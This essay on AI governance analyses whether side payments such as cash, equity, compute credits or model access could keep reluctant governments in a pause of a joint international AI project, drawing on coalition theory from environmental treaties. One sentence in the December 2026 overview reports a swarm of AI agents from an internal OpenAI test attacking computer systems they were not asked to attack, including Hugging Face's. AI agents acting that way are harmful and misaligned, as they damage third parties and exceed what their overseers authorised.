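# Compensating governments that oppose a pause in a joint international AI project

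## What a pause would cost a reluctant member government

In a joint international AI project, several governments would fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. No such project exists, but writers on AI policy have proposed several designs. Under any of them, the project may one day come close to building something dangerous, and most members may want to pause while some refuse. The majority could then offer the objectors a side payment, which is anything of value given to a party for joining or staying in an agreement it would otherwise reject. Here it might be money, access to future models, computing time or a share of the project's proceeds. One view is that such payments can sustain a pause. Another is that they reward dissent and so produce more of it, and a third is that penalties or shared control would work better. Judging between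 these views requires knowing what an objecting government would lose in a pause.

### What stops and what goes on

A pause is an agreed, temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. It would bind companies and agencies in the member states as well as the project itself, since otherwise a government could stop work in the shared laboratory and continue it at home. Businesses and ministries would keep using existing models, and researchers could keep examining them for faults, which is the main reason for pausing.

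Nobody has settled where to draw the line between the two. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the AI industry still lacks a standard even for slower development. Such a standard could be based on what models can do, how much computing power goes into them, or how a developer divides its resources between serving current models and building new ones. The choice affects which members bear the most burden. A limit on capability binds only the members close to it, while a limit on computing power falls hardest on whoever owns the most chips.

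A pause also goes further than the "pacing" that some companies now advocate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not to halt training. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A government that objects to a six-month pause might have quite different reasons from one that objects to a ten-year pause, and almost every cost below grows with the length of the pause.

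### Why members would value it differently

Governments disagree about the danger. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Singer reads this as partly a reaction to the prospect of American containment, and expects that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If that is right, evidence of risk would do more than money to change such a government's position. A government might also believe in the danger but deny it, because a sceptic can ask for more compensation.

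What a member loses in a pause also depends on how far it is from the frontier. A leading member gives up part of its lead over outsiders, while a trailing member gives up its chance to catch the leader and may be stuck in its current rank. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

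A pause would also put at risk what each government hopes to gain from AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have said AI is valuable for global competition. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters that month. A member with large AI companies and data centres of its own would also hear from their owners and employees, while a member that only buys access to models would notice little at first. Voters may instead favour a pause. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

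### The costs, and which of them money can cover

Idle investment is the easiest cost to estimate. A member may have bought chips, put up buildings, signed electricity contracts and hired specialists, all for training runs that the pause forbids. Chips lose value while idle because better ones come out. Some of the loss disappears if the same machines can run existing models for paying users, and an auditor could work out most of the remainder from invoices. Money compensates well for these losses, but less well for the political consequences. Trump, for example, has backed a rapid build-out of data centres despite local concerns (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), and would have to explain why if they then stood half empty.

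Delayed benefits are harder to compensate for than lost growth and tax revenue, which a side payment can replace. Amodei argues for a slowdown but also makes one of the strongest cases against delay. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people who fall ill during a pause, a payment can fund only existing treatments. The loss is smaller than it first looks, because current models remain useful and the pause postpones only what the next ones would add. But nobody knows how much that is, so a member could defend almost any estimate of the loss.

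A pause could also make a member government lose ground to rivals outside the project. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei on Anthropic's own recent delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival kept up its speed, a six-week pause would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it.

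Governments fear second place mostly for military reasons. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that AI may soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the worst case, in which the runner-up could face annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered dominance. The essay calls the race misguided for this reason. Cash compensation does not protect a member against such a defeat. The member could spend it on conventional defence, but that defence would fail if the fear is correct. The risk of pausing shrinks only if the outside rival also stops, or if the member receives something that itself changes the balance of power.

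Some observers think governments overrate this loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is more persuasive for a delay of weeks than for one of years, and it does not apply to a member that has no lead.

Finally, a reluctant government would fear that the project's own leading member will stop in public and continue in secret. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, treats this as the central problem in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If Beijing held back its developers while believing that American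 laboratories were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect.

A member that fears others will work in secret expects to lose from a pause even if everyone turns out to be honest. Suppose it puts the chance of secret work at one in five and would count the resulting loss of position as 100 on some scale of its own. Its expected loss is then 20. A payment worth 20 on that scale might persuade it to sign, but it would still put the chance of secret work at one in five and would go on looking for reasons to restart its own programme. A large offer from the leading member could even make things worse, since it might look like payment for a head start.

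Inspection directly lowers the chance of undetected cheating. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site in laboratories and data centres, question employees and examine the hardware, which would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide. Singer is more cautious and calls the science of verification nascent. Wagman does not expect perfect verification, and would settle for making cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

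### How a member can dissent

A dissenting member is a member government that opposes a pause and could vote against it, leave, or fail to comply. If the project's charter requires unanimity, one government can block the pause alone, but under majority rule a lone dissenter would be outvoted and then have to decide whether to comply. A threat to leave is stronger if the government can take useful things with it, such as chips on its own territory, trained staff, or knowledge of how the project builds its models. A government could also fail to comply without announcing it. For example, a ministry could let a domestic company continue its work, or not check whether it has stopped. This is the hardest form of dissent to prevent with compensation, because the other members may not be able to observe whether the government is doing what they paid for.

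What a government would get if it refused or left is its outside option. The arithmetic of a side payment starts there. Write *P* for what the member expects if it stays and pauses, *O* for its outside option, and *s* for the payment. Looking only at its own interest, the member stays if

*P* + *s* ≥ *O*,

so the smallest payment that keeps it in is *O* − *P*. If staying is worth 10 to a government and leaving is worth 13, a payment of 3 is enough.

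A pause can complicate this by raising *O*, because a government that leaves while the others are paused can catch up or pull ahead. Another complication is that only the member knows its own numbers. If its presence is worth 20 to the others, it could insist that leaving is worth 25 and ask for 15, when 3 would have been enough. Such a government is a strategic holdout, meaning one that withholds or delays its consent, or overstates its objection, to collect more. From outside, it looks much like a government with a real grievance, especially where the grievance concerns military position or lost benefits and there are no invoices to check.

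### Where things stand in December 2026

So far only companies have slowed down, and only a little. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents from an internal OpenAI test attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the general feeling was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

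Amodei's September essay adopted the petition's phrase and set out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and their companies would coordinate on standards and limits, and those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also scaled back development that month, according to ABC News. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation and reported the six-week delay, which moved the training of Anthropic's next model from November to January. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and says no incident prompted it.

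The same essay, by the best-known advocate of slowing down, opposes a pause for now, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Lifland disagrees. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

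The United States government relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord does not slow AI development, and its terms, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

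Judging by their public statements, the United States and China would both probably oppose a pause as members of a joint project. They are holding talks about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue by November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Xi Jinping spoke at the summit about keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained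 how this will work. In the same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues for putting pacing on the agenda in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

No joint project exists to observe, so researchers have studied the question mostly by analogy. Experts who discussed a slowdown deal with Fortune (2026) had nuclear arms control in mind. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation between countries to work out what the United States and China could verify. The closest evidence on payments comes from bargaining theory and laboratory experiments, from environmental funds, and from deals in which governments gave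 up weapons or resources. In most of those cases, the parties knew roughly what they were giving up. But a government that agrees to a pause gives up a model that nobody has built yet, and neither it nor the governments paying it can say what that model would have been worth.

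## What could be offered in exchange for consent

It may be impossible to price the model that a pause postpones, but most of what the majority could offer in return is familiar. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups the possibilities by stage of AI production. Governments can share the resources that go into AI systems (such as computing power, data and skilled staff), access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds. The report is mostly about what rich countries could do for poorer ones. Its advice on internet cables and training programmes matters little to a reluctant member of a frontier project, which would already have these, but the classification still applies.

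Opposing governments could be offered benefit sharing or power-sharing. Benefit sharing, such as a grant for hospitals, gives other states AI resources, systems or proceeds without much changing the balance of power. Power-sharing gives them capabilities or control rights that do change it, for example by handing over the weights of the best model (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let the holder run and modify it). The line is blurry, since a large enough sum of money also buys chips and weapons. Still, a government that objects because of lost revenue might accept benefits, while one that fears permanent second place may want power in return for the power it is losing.

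| Payment | Who pays | When it arrives | Worth during a pause | Can the payer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or a fund | Other members' treasuries, perhaps AI companies | At once or in instalments | Full value | Only the instalments still to come |
| Equity or a revenue share | The other owners, whose own shares shrink | Shares at once, profits later | Depends on earnings from existing models and hopes for later ones | With difficulty, once the recipient has legal title |
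| Compute credits | Whoever owns the data centres | Soon after the pause begins | High while demand for existing models lasts | Yes for cloud services, hardly for delivered chips |
| Access to existing models | The project or its contractors | At once | High for a government that lacks it | Yes, unless the recipient holds the weights |
| Guaranteed access to future models | The project | After the pause | Nothing usable yet | Yes, until delivery |

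### Cash and funds

Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer cash to goods or services of the same price because they can spend it on anything. Cash also keeps its value while development is stopped, so it is well suited to compensating for losses such as idle data centres and missing tax revenue. The difficulty is getting governments to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Voters who dislike aid to poor countries would probably object even more to paying a technological competitor.

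The members could spread the cost through a fund. One version in the same report would collect money from leading AI developers and the states that host them, and pay it out as grants. Another, the "AI Growth Bond", would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. Under a third proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

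These schemes serve economic development, and two of them would work badly in a pause. The Growth Bond would pay less if the pause reduced AI companies' earnings, and the Windfall Clause would pay nothing until companies made the profits that the pause delays. To compensate a dissenting member on time, contributors would have to pay into the fund beforehand or owe it a fixed sum however the industry was doing.

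### Shares in the project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers an unusually specific plan for dividing ownership. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows from Intelsat, which Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes as an international organisation founded to establish and own the global satellite communications system.

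The nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would hold 15% between them, with all nine investing in proportion to their shares. Later members, including companies, could buy 23% in stages. The last 10% would be for countries in good standing, whether or not they join. To qualify, a country must not have attacked members or used more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model without the project's permission. Half of this 10% would be split equally among the qualifying countries, and half according to population.

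Countries in good standing would also get cheap, restricted access to some of the project's models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The project would promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, and only these countries could trade in AI products.

Suppose the project is worth $10 trillion and 150 countries qualify. The reserved 10% is then worth $1 trillion, and the equal half gives each country about $3.3 billion. If those countries have 7 billion inhabitants, the other half comes to about $71 per person. A country of 10 million people would get another $700 million from it, and one of 1.4 billion people would get $100 billion. The equal half alone is worth $3,300 per person to a state with a million inhabitants, but less than 0.1% of annual output to a $5 trillion economy. It would therefore matter most to small states,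 few of which could build frontier AI anyway.

A pause would also reduce the value of the shares. An investor who discounts future income by 10% a year would value the project about 9% lower if all its profits came a year late. On the same $10 trillion, the American stake would lose about $470 billion and the other founders' stakes about $136 billion together. Ownership therefore gives a government a financial reason to oppose a pause. Compensating the United States in shares would take another 5.2% of the project, more than a third of the other founders' combined stake.

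A pause would reduce the value of shares in the project less, or not at all, if it made the project safer. For example, if a one-year pause raised the chance that the project ends well from 80% to 88%, the added safety would offset the loss from the delay. But a government would count this gain only if it believed the project was dangerous, and such a government would need less persuading to accept a pause. For a sceptical government, a share of the revenue from existing models would be better compensation, because that revenue would continue during the pause.

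Equity also gives a member a reason to stay only if the member would lose it by leaving. Shares that a government keeps either way add the same value to staying and leaving, so the payment it needs does not change. The Forethought plan puts this kind of condition on the reserved 10%, but its draft treaty has no such rule for the shares that founders have paid for.

Some governments may not regard a share of the project's benefits as payment for their consent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to make it. A government that accepted this argument could treat its share as something it was already owed and keep opposing the pause.

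### Whose consent the Forethought plan would require

Under the plan, votes are allocated by equity, except that companies' shares carry none. Most questions need only a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, although the draft treaty at the end of the plan mentions only the first condition. Major decisions include choosing the developer, deploying models, enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty. The plan does not list a pause among them, although Forethought sees great potential value in being able to halt development, even if only for some months at a time.

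If a pause counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can order or block it alone. The other founders might still need to be paid to comply, but their votes would not be needed for a majority.

The members might instead write the pause into the project's "responsible scaling policy", the rules that development has to follow. The draft treaty requires a supermajority to adopt that policy. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly 15 percentage points from other members to reach a supermajority. The other eight founders together hold exactly 15, so almost any one of them could block the pause unless later members voted for it.

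In practice, some shares would carry no votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that are in good standing but not members would seem to have no such influence. If companies also bought the entire 23% on sale, only the founders' 67% would carry votes. The United States would then have 78% of the votes and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

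If the other condition applies, six of the nine founders would have to agree to a pause, so any four could block it. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes, any four of them would own 7.5% of the project. If four founders were opposed, the other five would need to win over only one of them, which gives each of the four a reason to ask for a high price and also a reason to settle before another does.

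China could join as a later member. Even if it bought all 23%, it could not block a pause that the nine founders supported, because their 67% is just over the two-thirds needed. China's consent would still matter because it could carry on training at home. Founders would have physical safeguards as well as votes, since the plan gives them kill switches for the data centres and splits the encrypted model weights among them.

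### Buying in through the market

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI, open to investors from around the world and subject to rules set by the host government. In one illustration, shares come in three classes, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the host might restrict the others to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country.

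Foreign governments would buy these shares, whereas the Forethought plan gives some away. A government that pays the market price has not received a side payment, although the right to invest may be valuable to a government that would otherwise be shut out. A pause would not require foreign governments' consent either, because the host government could stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Foreign shareholders could only vote, sue or lobby.

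Under the model, a dissenting government would get a more secure form of ownership. Bostrom argues that established property law may prove more reliable than an institution invented for AGI, and he proposes that the host government promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. He does not think such stakes would make America's rivals give up their own AI programmes today, but they might make those programmes less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, he thinks the prospect of gains from the shares could conceivably persuade them to do so. Like the Forethought shares, this works best on governments that already accept the danger.

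### Computing time that a pause sets free

A compute credit is a claim on a set amount of computing time, which the provider may limit to running existing models. A pause would make the credits cheaper to provide, since the machines that had been developing new models would be available for other uses.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an idea of the amounts of compute involved. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then move some of it away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, such research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, or about 2.7 times as much. Most of the rest goes to safety research and to programs that check for misuse. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January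 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

Those figures are for a slowdown, and a pause would also free the remaining 19%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considers requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which it describes as essentially a pause. The rule would have gaps, since companies could stockpile training data for later and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

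Customers would probably use the computing time freed by a pause. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply, so computing credits would be valuable during a pause, at least at first. But customers want better models as well as more computing time, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes both in an economic model of an AI laboratory. A pause gives customers more computing time but no better models to run, so the value of each extra hour may fall as the pause goes on.

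Credits would also take computing time from safety research, which the pause is meant to allow. In Gan's baseline case, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Safety research lowers that chance to 51%, but it uses computing time that customers would otherwise get, most of it early on. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the trade-off would be real, because the project cannot give a dissenting member the same hour of computing time it uses to study its own models. The AI Futures Project's August proposal, which covers a slowdown that still allows some training, addresses this by setting minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.

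Only a government with a lot of compute can offer compute credits in exchange for consent. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one. The United States could therefore offer credits to almost any other member, but if it were the one opposing a pause, the others could offer it little compute beyond what it already had.

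Whether credits are benefit sharing or power-sharing depends on how they are delivered. A cloud provider can adjust or withdraw computing time, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. Chips shipped to the recipient's own territory are harder to control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing even during a pause that everyone observes, so a secret programme could reach the frozen frontier sooner, and shipping chips would add to this problem.

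### Access to models, now and later

Existing models are the quickest thing to share, but many governments can already buy access to them. Those governments would gain only a lower price or whatever the public version leaves out. Access would mean more to countries that the providers exclude. Dennis and colleagues report that, as of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld their main models from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Syria.

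The provider can adjust access in several ways to keep it on the side of benefit sharing:

- It can offer a narrow model, for medicine or logistics say, in place of a general one.
- It can offer a model one to three generations behind its best.
- It can monitor use as it happens, audit it from time to time, or hardly check at all.
- It can provide an API, which it can switch off, or hand over weights, which it cannot take back.
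- It can permit only inference, meaning the running of a finished model, and limit the speed or the number of copies.

Access to a model one generation behind the best is a less attractive offer during a pause, because the gap stays open until development restarts. A member might accept the older model for civilian purposes and still worry that the leading member's army has a better one.

Being able to withdraw access helps the provider enforce the pause, but it makes the payment worth less to the recipient. A government that reorganises its hospitals or tax offices around a foreign model is easier to pressure afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that "sharing" can resemble dependency. Its example is genetic resources, where poorer countries have usually not received the benefits of research that used them, despite several international agreements.

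Guaranteed access to future models is the compensation that best matches what a pause takes away, but it arrives last. The project would owe access only after development had resumed and produced a model, so a longer pause would increase a member's losses and delay its compensation. Suppose a member values access to the next model at 100. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the project will restart and deliver the model in two years, and an 80% chance that the others will then keep their word. The promise is worth 56 to that member, or about 46 if it discounts the future by 10% a year. If it wanted 50 for its consent, it would reject the discounted offer, although the others might believe they had offered twice what it wanted.

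Unlike money, such a guarantee could still give a member much less reason to fear coming second, because it would be sure of getting the next model on the same day as the leader, with the same rights to use it. The leading member would be sharing power and giving up its lead. Dennis and colleagues also note that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology brings a trailing state close enough to the front that it decides to race after all.

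## The case that compensation can hold a pause together

No authority can order a sovereign government to stay in a joint project, so the project lasts only if each member does at least as well inside it as outside. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing. Supporters of compensation argue that a pause can meet it even when some members lose by pausing. If the total gains from the pause exceed the losses, the members that gain can pay the ones that lose and still come out ahead. On this view, a member can object in good faith, like a farmer whose land a city wants to flood for a reservoir. The farmer would lose land so that other people could have water, and they can afford to pay for it.

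### The two conditions

The condition for keeping one member in a pause, *P* + *s* ≥ *O*, has to hold for every member *i*, each with its own payoff, payment and outside option:

*Pᵢ* + *sᵢ* ≥ *Oᵢ*

The payment *sᵢ* is positive for a member that receives money and negative for one that pays. If no outsider contributes, the payments add up to zero. Adding up the condition over all members therefore removes the payments and leaves

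Σ*Pᵢ* ≥ Σ*Oᵢ*

Payments can keep every member in the pause only if the members' combined payoffs from pausing at least equal the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave. If the total is smaller, paying one member enough to stay leaves too little for another. If the total is large enough, payments can always give each member what it would get by leaving and then divide any surplus. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, set out both the individual and the group condition for pollution treaties. Economists call the group condition "potential internal stability", potential because someone still has to arrange the payments.

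Suppose a project has three members and measures every payoff against a world in which nobody pauses.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pause | 40 | 20 | −15 | 45 |
| C leaves, A and B pause | 15 | 5 | 3 | 23 |
| What each would get by leaving alone | 10 | 6 | 3 | 19 |

C loses 15 in a full pause and would get 3 by leaving, so it needs at least 18 to stay. If it stays, A gains 25 and B gains 15, or 40 together. Any payment from 18 to 40 therefore leaves all three at least as well off as if C had left. They would have to bargain over the exact amount, which opponents of compensation consider its main weakness.

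The group condition also holds, by 45 to 19. If the members split the spare 26 equally, C would receive about 26.7, with A paying 21.3 and B paying 5.3. The payers' outside options matter only near the top of the range. If C received 40 and A and B each contributed exactly what they had gained, B would be left with 5, less than the 6 it could get by leaving. A could cover the missing 1, but would then be worse off than in a pause without C. The highest payment at which no member would prefer another arrangement is therefore 39.

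A large enough outside option makes the deal impossible. If C could use the others' pause to take a commanding lead, and valued that lead at 30, the outside options would add up to 46. The full pause is worth only 45, so no payment could keep all three in the pause.

C's outside option also depends on how A and B react when it leaves. *Climate Coalitions* (Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens, 2007) compares two assumptions that economists make about this. Under one, the remaining members keep cooperating, as A and B do in the example, and the country that left can free-ride, benefiting from their restraint without contributing. Under the other, cooperation ends and there is nothing left to free-ride on. If C's exit ended the pause, C would get 0 instead of 3 and would stay for a payment of 15. But A and B would have to be willing to restart development once C had left, and so give up the 20 they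 could still get by pausing without it.

### What the treaty models found

The closest theory concerns environmental treaties. Cleaner air, like a safer pace of AI development, benefits countries whether or not they helped bring it about, so each country would prefer that the others do the work.

In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) showed that stable agreements on pollution exist but tend to include only some of the negotiating countries. The members can use their gains to pay others to join, and in some cases every country ends up cooperating. But expanding the group this way requires some form of commitment.

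Payments alone do little among identical countries, as a small example shows. Suppose there are ten countries, each unit of pollution avoided is worth 1 to every country, and avoiding *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country acting alone avoids 1 unit. Treaty members also count the benefits to each other, so in a treaty of four each avoids 4 units. Together with the six outsiders they avoid 22 units, and each member gets 14 after subtracting its cost of 8. If one member leaves, the other three cut back to 3 units each and the total falls to 16, but the leaver's cost falls to 0.5, so it gets 15.5. Each of the four would gain 1.5 by leaving, so none has anything to spare to persuade another to stay. A treaty of three just holds, because each member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves.

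If one of the ten countries suffers 19 times as much from each unit of pollution as each of the others does, the group condition holds for all ten, but only narrowly, since it fails at 18 times. The badly affected country gains so much from everyone's restraint that it can pay the other nine to stay.

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, solved this kind of model in full for two types of country. They also found a limit of three members when countries are identical. When pollution harms some countries more than others, payments can bring in more countries as the difference grows, and one or two badly affected countries make all the payments. Differences in the cost of cutting pollution help much less. As more low-cost countries join, each has more to gain by leaving, while the money available to keep them grows more slowly or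 even shrinks.

In a pause, the harm a government expects if development continues is like the harm from pollution, and what it gives up by stopping is like the cost of cutting pollution. If the pollution result carries over, compensation works best when a few governments are much more worried than the rest. Disagreement about the danger would then be the main reason payments could work, even though it looks like the main obstacle to a pause. Compensation would help less if governments were equally worried and differed only in how many idle chips they had.

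Other models also support the use of payments, but some suggest that the resulting treaties may achieve little. Diamantoudi and colleagues assume that each further unit of pollution does more damage than the last, and find that even then payments can produce large treaties. In one set of simulations, a single badly affected country could keep ten others in the treaty if it suffered about 22 times as much as they did. With two such countries, the figure rose to about 381 times, because each also had an incentive to let the other pay. Three or more badly affected countries could not be kept in at all. Even the large treaties reduced pollution and raised welfare very little, a pattern known as the "paradox of cooperation".

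A pause may avoid that paradox. The countries that join for money in these simulations contribute little to the total reduction. A dissenting member that trains frontier models could create the danger the others paused to prevent, even if it acted alone, so its consent would be worth far more to them than a minor polluter's signature. Paying a dozen governments without frontier programmes would probably achieve as little as the payments in the simulations, because it more closely resembles them.

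Simulations with real countries are more encouraging for partial agreements than for universal ones. Bréchet and colleagues updated a climate model that Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus had used in a 2006 study of stable coalitions. It divides the world into six regions, which can form 57 coalitions of two or more. Without payments, only seven would keep all their members. With payments, 46 could, because they gained enough in total to give each member what it could get by free-riding. The coalition of all six regions did not gain enough. The best coalition that payments could hold together included the United States, China, Japan, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world, but left out Europe.

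Bréchet and colleagues then made climate damage rise more steeply with temperature. The gain from worldwide cooperation tripled, but the group condition became harder to meet for 19 of the 57 coalitions, and six that had met it no longer did. Greater danger increases the benefit of joining in restraint, but also the benefit of leaving it to others. Alarming evidence about AI would therefore not necessarily make a pause easier to hold together.

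Dong surveyed this literature in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and found that payments hardly help when countries are alike and often help when they differ, but that no general theoretical conclusion is possible so far.

### Why the payers may have to commit first

Paying others to join makes membership more expensive for the countries already inside. Any of them could leave, enjoy the larger treaty's benefits and let the remaining members pay for it. If enough members reason this way, the offer undermines the group making it. Carraro and Siniscalco's scheme therefore requires commitment, and some later models likewise assume that a core of worried countries commits to cooperating before it offers money to the rest.

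Scott Barrett's *International cooperation for sale* (2001) does not rely on such a promise. As Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge explain, Barrett assumes that countries differ so much that some would never join a treaty without being paid. Because everyone knows this, payments go to new members rather than to countries that would have joined anyway. Barrett found that a treaty with payments could then sustain far more cooperation than one without. His model fits a pause more closely than models in which countries choose how much to cut, because each country can only pollute or abate.

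In a joint project whose members are less sharply divided, A and B would need to make a credible commitment, which is a promise that others expect them to keep because breaking it would be impossible or would leave them worse off. Before making C an offer, they might bind themselves to pausing, and to paying compensation, for a fixed period. This solution is somewhat circular, since governments that could reliably bind themselves to a pause would have solved much of the problem already. Still, a joint project might make such promises easier to keep than a climate treaty does. Under Forethought's plan, for example, the founders would hold kill switches for the data centres, whereas countries in a climate treaty have no such control over each other's coal plants.

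The promise would also have to hold as members' circumstances change. A common rule in this literature gives each member its outside option plus a share of the surplus. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) found that this rule is no longer the best one once countries can renegotiate. Members of a joint project would renegotiate whenever they extended the pause. Suppose C's outside option rises from 3 to 10 in the first year because it could now overtake the others more easily. It then needs 25 instead of 18. A and B could still afford that, but a payment of 20, which was enough at the start of the year, would no longer keep C in.

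Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge also assume that a country that signs will comply fully. So their results show at most that payments can get a government to agree to a pause. Ensuring that it complies would still require inspection.

### Versions for AI

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. A coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Its members would share the benefits of AI, partly to make up for the burdens regulation placed on them. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from weapons. They call this kind of deal a "Grand Bargain", in which a country can access the benefits only if it takes part in the safety agreement.

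Dennis and colleagues also explain how shared benefits could make a government less eager to race. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. Before subtracting the cost of racing, a government with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect 20, so a guaranteed 25 is better. A government that rates its chance at one in two would need at least 50. In either case, the offer works only if the government trusts the promise.

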